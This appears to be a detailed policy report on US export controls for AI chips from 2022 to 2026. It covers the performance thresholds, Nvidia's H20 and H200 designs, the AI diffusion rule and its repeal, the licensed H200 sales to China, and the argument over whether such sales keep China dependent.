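The A100 needs a licence on two grounds, since its TPP is above 4,800 and its density is above 5.92. The H100 needs one on the same grounds and exceeds both thresholds by a much wider margin.

The H20 stays below every threshold:

- Its TPP of 2,368 is under 4,800.
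- Its TPP is above 1,600, but its density of 2.9 is under 5.92, so it does not need a licence on that ground.
- Its density is above 1.6, so a TPP of 2,400 would have required a notice to BIS. The H20 misses that figure by 32.
- Its TPP is above 1,600, so a density of 3.2 would also have required a notice. The H20 misses that by about 0.3.

The H20 would have reached the TPP threshold of 2,400 at 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so Nvidia kept it to 148 trillion. It also needed a large die, because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 reaches the density threshold of 3.2 if its die is 740 square millimetres or smaller. The density rule thus encouraged Nvidia to spread a modest amount of computing power over a very large die, which is lawful but wastes factory capacity.

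The 2023 BIS test no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. The test did not count memory either. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the standard H100. When a language model writes an answer, its chips must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, and they often spend more time on this than on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore a good chip for running finished models, though a poor substitute for the H100 in training.

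### December 2024: memory and more tools

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to the control list through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), because it judged that advanced AI models need this memory's capacity and speed. The control applies to memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. Chinese chip designers needed this memory for their own AI processors.

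According to the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS still allowed certain memory to go to American-owned and some allied-owned companies in the restricted countries without an individual licence. The control also did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed on sale until BIS required a licence for it in April 2025.

The same package restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three software tools, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reports that BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed the entries for 14 others. Some of the added organisations made advanced chips or might later do so, and others made chipmaking tools, which China needed to replace foreign suppliers.

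BIS had found that these Chinese buyers were turning to tools made outside the United States, so it issued two new foreign direct product rules covering tools with even an indirect link to American technology. For example, a chipmaking machine built in Singapore can fall under US law when it goes to a restricted buyer if even one of the chips that control it was made with American equipment. BIS told exporters to presume that any chip had been made with such equipment unless they could establish otherwise.

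This let Washington claim authority over nearly every modern chipmaking machine in the world. BIS then exempted many shipments from countries it trusted to control the equipment themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. The broad claim probably gave Washington more leverage to get allies to adopt their own rules, but it also gave foreign toolmakers a reason to avoid American parts.

BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. The 2022 rule had used the spacing of features on a chip, with a threshold of 18 nanometres. Manufacturers could stay above that threshold and still fit in much more memory by designing more compact cells or stacking layers. The old definition therefore missed high-bandwidth memory. BIS now counted DRAM as advanced if each memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

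Several new warning signs dealt with evasion by chip factories. One concerns a factory that says it makes only older chips but is physically connected to a building that makes advanced ones. BIS treats the two as a single plant unless the exporter can show that they are separate. Under another, suppliers should look closely at a new customer whose managers also work for a company on the Entity List.

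### Why Nvidia kept finding room

BIS had now published a limit twice, and each time Nvidia adapted an existing chip to fit below it within weeks or months. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800. Nvidia could move faster because it was mostly disabling or slowing parts of chips it already made, while BIS had to gather evidence, consult other agencies and write a definition that would apply to every manufacturer.

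Publishing precise limits makes this kind of redesign almost inevitable. Exporters need to know what they may sell, and in 2023 several of them complained that the original formula was too vague. But a company that knows the limit has a strong incentive to sell the best product below it. BIS could have set a much lower threshold, but that would have restricted more ordinary commercial chips, which it said it wanted to avoid. It could also send a notice to an individual company, as it did in August 2022. Notices are quicker, but each one binds only the company that receives it.

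Each version of the test also measured only part of what makes a chip useful for AI. The 2022 version set no limit on processing speed for chips with slow links to other chips. In 2023 BIS limited processing speed but not memory or link speed. The December 2024 rule restricted memory sold separately, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not restrict the memory in an H20.

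The H800, Nvidia's redesign for the 2022 rule, kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20, its redesign for the 2023 rule, kept about 15%. Nvidia therefore engineered its way around the 2022 rule but was much less successful with the 2023 rule, at least for training. The practical effect depends on how many chips Chinese companies bought and what they had already stockpiled.

### What the rules say about dangerous models

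In the 2022 rule, BIS treated AI mainly as a way to make China's military and police more effective. By October 2023 it was also addressing the models themselves, calling large "dual-use" (general-purpose) foundation models "particularly problematic" if they had capabilities of concern. It argued that such models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, and listed other military uses from target recognition to cyberattacks.

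A member of the public commented that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and "become a threat to the world at large". BIS's entire published reply was "BIS agrees." The comment was mostly about military use, so the reply is weak evidence that BIS had any wider concern.

The December 2024 rule comes closer to the fears of people who worry about catastrophe. In it, BIS warned that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" and support powerful cyberattacks. The worry about non-experts differs from the one about China's army, since a terrorist group could misuse a model from any country, but BIS still used it to justify restricting one set of countries. The rule also mentioned tools with "increasingly autonomous capabilities", but that passage concerns national security applications and does not discuss developers losing control of their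 own systems.

In 2023, BIS raised one idea that would have limited how chips could be used, whoever owned them. It asked for proposals for hardware that could not take part in very large training runs. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but only at 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the group, about 900 times slower than an H100's links. The devices would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamper-proof parts. A buyer could then train small or medium-sized models but would struggle to combine many groups to train a frontier one.

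BIS offered to exempt such products from the chip controls, so the idea might have let companies safely sell more chips abroad. BIS did not propose the same limits for data centres in the United States. The December 2024 rule did not adopt the idea.

None of the three rules set a safety condition on American developers, who could buy any number of H100s without testing their models. BIS could hardly have done so through export rules, but the omission matters for any claim that the controls were a safety policy. The rules also did not restrict model weights. If an American company trained a model that could help a non-expert build a weapon and then published it, someone in China could download it without importing a chip.

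## What did the AI diffusion rule do, and why was it withdrawn?

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule controlled model weights for the first time and required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It came closer to a policy on catastrophic AI risk than any earlier chip rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

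### Three groups of countries

BIS had used its earlier rules to try to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and a few other countries. The diffusion rule was also meant to give it some control over where anyone could build a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The rule kept the 2023 definition of a controlled chip, extended the licence requirement to the whole world, and set different terms for three groups of countries.

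The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could receive chips there without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. BIS said it had chosen places where the government took measures against diversion and companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

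For China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

All remaining countries formed a middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They could buy chips under a licence up to a national quota. The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it used the chips, so an Indian company building a data centre in Germany did not get the same treatment as a German one.

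### The quotas in chips

BIS stated its limits in TPP. Dividing by the H100's 15,824 gives the number of H100s each limit allowed. For the national quota,

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips,

and for the exception that BIS made for small orders,

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
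| One country's quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same quota if BIS doubled it | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The national quota was a ceiling for the whole three years. BIS would presume approval until a country reached it, then deny further applications. A government that gave the US government suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

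Under the small-order exception, a buyer in the middle group could get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it was within the limit. These orders would not have counted towards the country's quota, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips. Thirty buyers could therefore together have acquired the equivalent of a country's three-year quota in one year. BIS would at least have known about these purchases, since exporters had to send it each buyer's certificate.

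The exception was too small for frontier training. If H100s run at 30% of their peak speed, 1,700 of them would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS controlled a model's weights. A country that put its whole quota into one cluster of 50,000 would need about 11 weeks, so it could have trained a very advanced model by the standards of early 2025. But BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, and thought the quota would keep these countries short of the frontier.

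### Approved data centres

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users", whose data centres could receive them without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it in two.

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group, of which up to 70,000 could be in a single country such as India.

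Companies from the middle group could apply for approval country by country, if their government had reached an arrangement with the US government. Their allowance grew every quarter until 2027. BIS set it about 12 months behind its estimate of the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. Several companies could each have an allowance in the same country, so a country whose government cooperated could end up with far more than 50,000 chips.

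In exchange, approved companies took on detailed security duties. Their data centres had to meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. Companies had to vet staff for ties to China and other embargoed countries, keep logs of how customers used the machines, and report a stolen chip within 30 days.

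### The control on model weights

The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold is about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and Grok 4 would have exceeded it by a similar factor. BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It believed that models below the threshold were already too widespread to control.

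Outside the partner group, BIS would deny licences by default. Companies from the partner group could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met the main security requirements. They had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

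BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips subject to its rules. A French developer using Nvidia chips would have come under American law, though it would usually have qualified for the exception. BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they trained such a model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, they had to ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad.

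None of this applied to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would want to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever a developer in any country, including China, published a stronger open model. Customers could still use even the most advanced closed models through apps and online services.

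### How close was this to a policy on catastrophic risk?

BIS had previously written mostly about China's army and police, but in this rule it also discussed at length what criminals or terrorists might do with a model. According to BIS, experts across the government had concluded that improving models would "enable malicious actors to engage in activities that pose profound risks". One example was a model trained on chemical or biological data helping a non-expert design and produce a weapon cheaply. BIS warned that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities", and noted that anyone with the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

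BIS also argued, as people worried about AI catastrophe often do, that delay would leave more time for safety work. It said that letting the technology spread in stages would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation" of models, and the development of safety measures before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. It quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections.

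Judging by these passages, the diffusion rule was the first chip control that BIS justified largely by the spread of dangerous models, regardless of who held them. Its control on model weights was a sensible response to part of that danger, because someone who copies a set of weights once can send them anywhere, while a chip thief has to move heavy hardware and keep stealing more of it.

But BIS did not require anyone to use the time. A developer could train, release or export a model without testing whether it could help build a weapon. BIS wrote of "robust security and safety standards" for foreign data centres, but the duties it listed were about theft, tampering and untrustworthy staff. It did ask the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, to help determine which closed models were weaker than the best open one, but the purpose was to decide which models needed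 a licence. A very dangerous model could still meet every condition for export to Norway.

BIS also did not restrict the publication of model weights. Its security requirements exempted developers who published their weights intentionally, so a company required to guard its weights abroad behind windowless walls could still have lawfully posted them online. BIS defended the exemption by saying that no known open model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that open models helped small companies and safety researchers. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

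The rule did even less about loss of control. A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre might slow an AI system that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but BIS justified its control on model weights as a protection against theft and misuse. Like the earlier rules, this one did not limit American developers at home.

### Objections and replies

American industry and several US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster. One complaint was that the rule would burden American companies, which would have had to plan their foreign data centres around BIS's percentages. They would also have had to keep half their computing power at home, a requirement that did not bind their rivals in France or Japan. BIS had already argued that trade would continue "largely unimpeded" because the rule focused on the frontier. It estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, and it exempted private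 companies that needed chips only to develop, make or store hardware. This is a fair answer for small buyers, but less so for the large cloud companies whose business the rule was meant to shape.

The country list was harder to defend. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market. Spain and Ireland were on it, while Portugal and Poland, both NATO allies, were grouped with countries that had much weaker ties to the United States. BIS gave two general criteria for the list but no reasons for individual countries. Friendly governments left off the list could double their quotas and seek approval for their companies, but Poland would still have had to negotiate for something Germany got automatically.

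Critics also feared that countries facing a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. Defenders could reply that China made too few AI chips to replace Nvidia's, and that most countries would want fewer than 50,000 H100s by 2027. Both points may have been true in 2025, but governments plan data centres and power supplies over longer periods. BIS set no quotas beyond 2027, so a government planning for 2030 could not know how many American chips it would be able to buy, and had some reason to keep open the option of buying Chinese ones. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how buyers would have behaved under it.

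The best argument for worldwide licensing was that chips were leaking through third countries. BIS again pointed to purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and worldwide licensing would have let it track where large numbers of chips were going. The Trump administration accepted part of this argument in November 2026, when it required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for certain American-owned buyers. That suggests the problem was real, but that BIS could address it without requiring licences for sales to countries such as Poland.

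### May 2025: a rule in force but not enforced

The diffusion rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, had told enforcement officials to disregard it. Kharon, a company that sells compliance research, reported that BIS objected to "burdensome" requirements. The department also called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States dominant in AI.

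BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, which the law firm Akin Gump lists in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. One was a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, and another advised companies on how to prevent diversion. The third applied General Prohibition 10 to China's own advanced chips. That provision forbids people to deal in goods they know are involved in an export violation, so foreign buyers of Chinese AI chips now had to consider whether they might be breaking American law. BIS had dropped quotas that might have driven countries towards Chinese chips, and was now using guidance to discourage them from buying those chips.

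The announcement did not repeal the rule. The web version of the press release said that the department had "announced" the rule's rescission, while the PDF version said that it had "initiated" it. The department later explained that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Any company that shipped 5,000 H100s to Poland without a licence in early 2026 was relying on a promise that BIS would not enforce a rule that was still law. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Morrison Foerster added that exporters could not tell whether the parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

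BIS made one attempt to fix this. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, it sent the White House a final rule on February 26, 2026, to repeal parts of the framework and replace them with something simpler (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026), then withdrew it about two weeks later (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject them. The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).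 It found that the planned repeal was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review on that point. But the refusal to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter and suspended real obligations, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the diffusion rule was still "legally in effect" a year after officials had stopped applying it.

### November 2026: what BIS repealed and what it kept

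BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its control on remote access. BIS did not mention the repeal in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It removed the control on model weights, several of the licence exceptions, and the worldwide licensing on which the national quotas were based. It went back to requiring licences for the countries it had listed before 2025, and added the five where it saw a risk of diversion.

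BIS kept two parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the exception for private companies that develop, make or store chips and servers outside the embargoed countries. They may not use the chips to train AI models, and their products must go to customers outside those countries. This lets a factory in Malaysia, for example, assemble servers without applying for a licence for each delivery of chips.

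BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American law still covers a chip made in Taiwan with American technology wherever the seller sends it, even if no licence is currently needed for that destination. BIS can therefore add another country to its licensing list later. But BIS no longer specifically controls the weights of frontier models, so an American developer can now store them in many countries without meeting the security requirements that BIS wrote in 2025.

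## Why were H20 and H200 chips licensed for sale to China?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Within eight months it had agreed to let the company sell both the H20 and the much faster H200, in return for a share of the revenue. Officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise turn to Huawei. By November 2026 BIS had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the Chinese government had let in few of them and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

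### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the export control thresholds of October 2023. On April 9, 2025, US officials told the company that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads its memory) or the speed of its links to other chips. They said buyers might use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308. Officials imposed these requirements by notifying the companies individually, without publishing a new rule.

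Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that, as a further condition, Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

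The legal basis was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind BIS's rules, forbids fees for licence applications.

On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials later urged companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million.

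### Why a slow chip mattered

The H20's fast memory made up for its slow arithmetic in some jobs but not in others.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip reads all the weights once for each token. Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each. They fill 70 gigabytes, so they fit on a single H20. Reading them once takes

70 gigabytes ÷ 4,000 gigabytes per second ≈ 17.5 milliseconds.

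Each weight takes part in about two operations, so the arithmetic takes

140 billion ÷ 296 trillion per second ≈ 0.5 milliseconds.

The H20 spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, so it generates at most 57 tokens a second. An H200 would generate about 69, even though it does arithmetic more than six times as fast.

A company with many customers can have a chip generate several answers at once, so that each read of the model's weights serves all of them. On these figures, arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit at about 37 simultaneous answers on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. This estimate leaves out the memory each conversation needs, which would make bandwidth matter more. The H20 therefore comes close to the H200 when serving a few users quickly, but falls well behind when serving many.

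In training, a chip works on many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters far more. The last row of the table is based on the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and the assumption that the chips run at 30% of peak speed.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 compared with H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 6.7 times |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 times |
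| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | Same |
| Chips needed to train GPT-4 in 100 days | 52,000 | 7,800 | 15% as many |

By 2025 the distinction between training chips and inference chips was also becoming less useful. Developers increasingly trained models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. Much of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and suits the H20. Licensing the H200 was still a much larger concession, because it gave Chinese developers a chip that was good at both training and inference.

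### The January 2026 rule

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The decision followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the aim as strengthening national security.

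The rule that followed in January replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above the chips it wanted to allow. The new TPP limit was almost nine times the 2,400 threshold for requiring a notice under the 2023 rule.

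An exporter also had to show that its total sales of a chip to China and Macau would be no more than half its sales of that chip to US customers. BIS measured both in TPP and counted US sales from the chip's launch. The earlier rules had encouraged Nvidia to design chips especially for China. This condition addressed that weakness, because a chip with no US sales could not be sold to China at all. But the H200 had been on the US market for well over a year, so its limit was high.

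The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed to make chips of the same or a better class for the United States. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale had to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' performance.

The license conditions also barred the use of the chips for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes. Buyers had to describe their physical security and how they would prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips over a network. Exporters had to list any remote customers from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

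If the buyer rented out computing power, the exporter also had to verify that nobody would transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese cloud company from publicly releasing the weights of such a model. This condition is the closest to a control on dangerous models, but it applies to harmless models too, and BIS would struggle to prove a breach. No condition required buyers to test what their models could do.

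The government collected its 25% as a tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China, AsiaOne reports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new review policy covered only exports from the United States, and the testing had to take place there. The security rule so sent the chips through American customs, where the government could charge an import tariff and avoid the ban on export taxes.

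### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and the administration both had an interest in the revenue. They also argued that Chinese companies that buy Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, and would have to redo much of that work to switch. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Each order to Nvidia would also deprive Huawei of income and experience with demanding customers.

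Khan and Flynn proposed a similar policy at CSET in 2020. They wanted to sell China commercial chips but deny it the machines to make its own. So people who worried about AI risk have also taken this argument seriously.

Officials also thought Huawei was catching up. According to press reports quoted in a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025), they had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The committee questioned this comparison. Huawei's system links 384 weaker chips to match the performance of Nvidia's 72. A company that needs five times as many chips for the same work will run short much sooner, especially when export controls limit how many its suppliers can make.

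Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the idea that sales would hold back Chinese competitors a "fantasy". He told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). A week later the committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill restricting such exports (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that limited sales relieve the pressure on China and give it time to move to its own chips (FDD, 2026).

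In December 2026, Huang replied that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

The dependence argument holds only if American chips replace Chinese ones. If Chinese companies are short of computing power, they will buy every H200 and every Huawei chip they can get, and the sales will add to their computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips. They seem to have been short of it in 2026. An unofficial seller's price for a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A buyer who could get equally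 good Chinese chips would be unlikely to have paid that much.

The argument also holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent on US chips. The Congressional Research Service, which also records the case for loosening the controls, points out that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms improved. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

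If that report is right, Beijing had found a sensible response to the American strategy. Huawei would keep the large and growing market for running models, while Nvidia would supply chips for training them, where Chinese products were weakest. This split is unfortunate for anyone worried about dangerous models, because the American chips would be used to build the most capable systems.

The sellers' argument may have been stronger before October 2022, when Chinese companies had less reason to expect that Washington would cut them off. The controls themselves arguably made Beijing so reluctant to rely on Nvidia. But an offer of chips in 2026 could not undo that reluctance, particularly after a minister had announced that the purpose was addiction. Dependence on chips also gives Washington less leverage than dependence on a service would, because the H200s already in China would keep working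 for years after the United States stopped selling them.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026), and BIS had approved 879,868 for export from December 2025 through May 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

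EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals for seven large companies, which come to 572,000 chips:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
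| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, and an MI325X does somewhat more. If all the approved chips had arrived, Chinese companies would have gained about as much computing power as a leading American developer had at the end of 2025.

But the records, dated May 11, describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August China was letting H200s in under its own case-by-case import licences, but each company had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

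In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved large imports.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

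These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. At $25,000 a chip, which is low given what Chinese buyers were paying for servers, the money would have bought fewer than 100,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or may have recorded them in another quarter, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high. Nvidia's approvals in the May records also fall slightly short of the reported stockpile. AMD received at least 300,000 of the approvals in those records, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia, though BIS may have approved more after May.

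By November Beijing was limiting the supply of H200s at least as much as Washington was, but Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The orders partly support the dependence argument, though their scale also suggests that Chinese suppliers could not meet demand.

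### How carefully did BIS review the applications?

Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). A BIS spokesperson said that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies. This is consistent with the report, since officials can consult a department and then overrule it.

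The published records gave critics more reasons to object. The committee said every application from Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, described as suspected smuggling fronts. Inquisitr reported that journalists had found the two firms' offices empty.

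Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed national security. But the Pentagon added some of these companies to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and BIS uses its own definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break its rule. They do show that the policy had moved far from the reasoning of 2022, when BIS had given up trying to separate China's civilian companies from its army.

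BIS approved only about a quarter of what companies had asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that officials did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", Inquisitr reports. But the approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because exporters who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need. The repeated figure of 75,000 looks more like a standard amount for each application than a judgement about each buyer.

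### What do paid licences say about the policy's purpose?

A payment to the US government does not make a chip less useful to China's army or a model trained on it less dangerous. Officials should have refused the money if they still believed what BIS wrote in 2022, but if they thought the chips were harmless, they had no security reason to require a licence.

A defender could answer that most risks are neither intolerable nor zero, and that governments often tax harmful activities they don't want to ban. The charge did rise from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the more powerful H200. But Trump said he reached the first rate by haggling with Huang, and officials published no estimate of the harm that either rate was supposed to reflect. The revenue was also small relative to the federal budget, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, though that is a significant sum for Nvidia.

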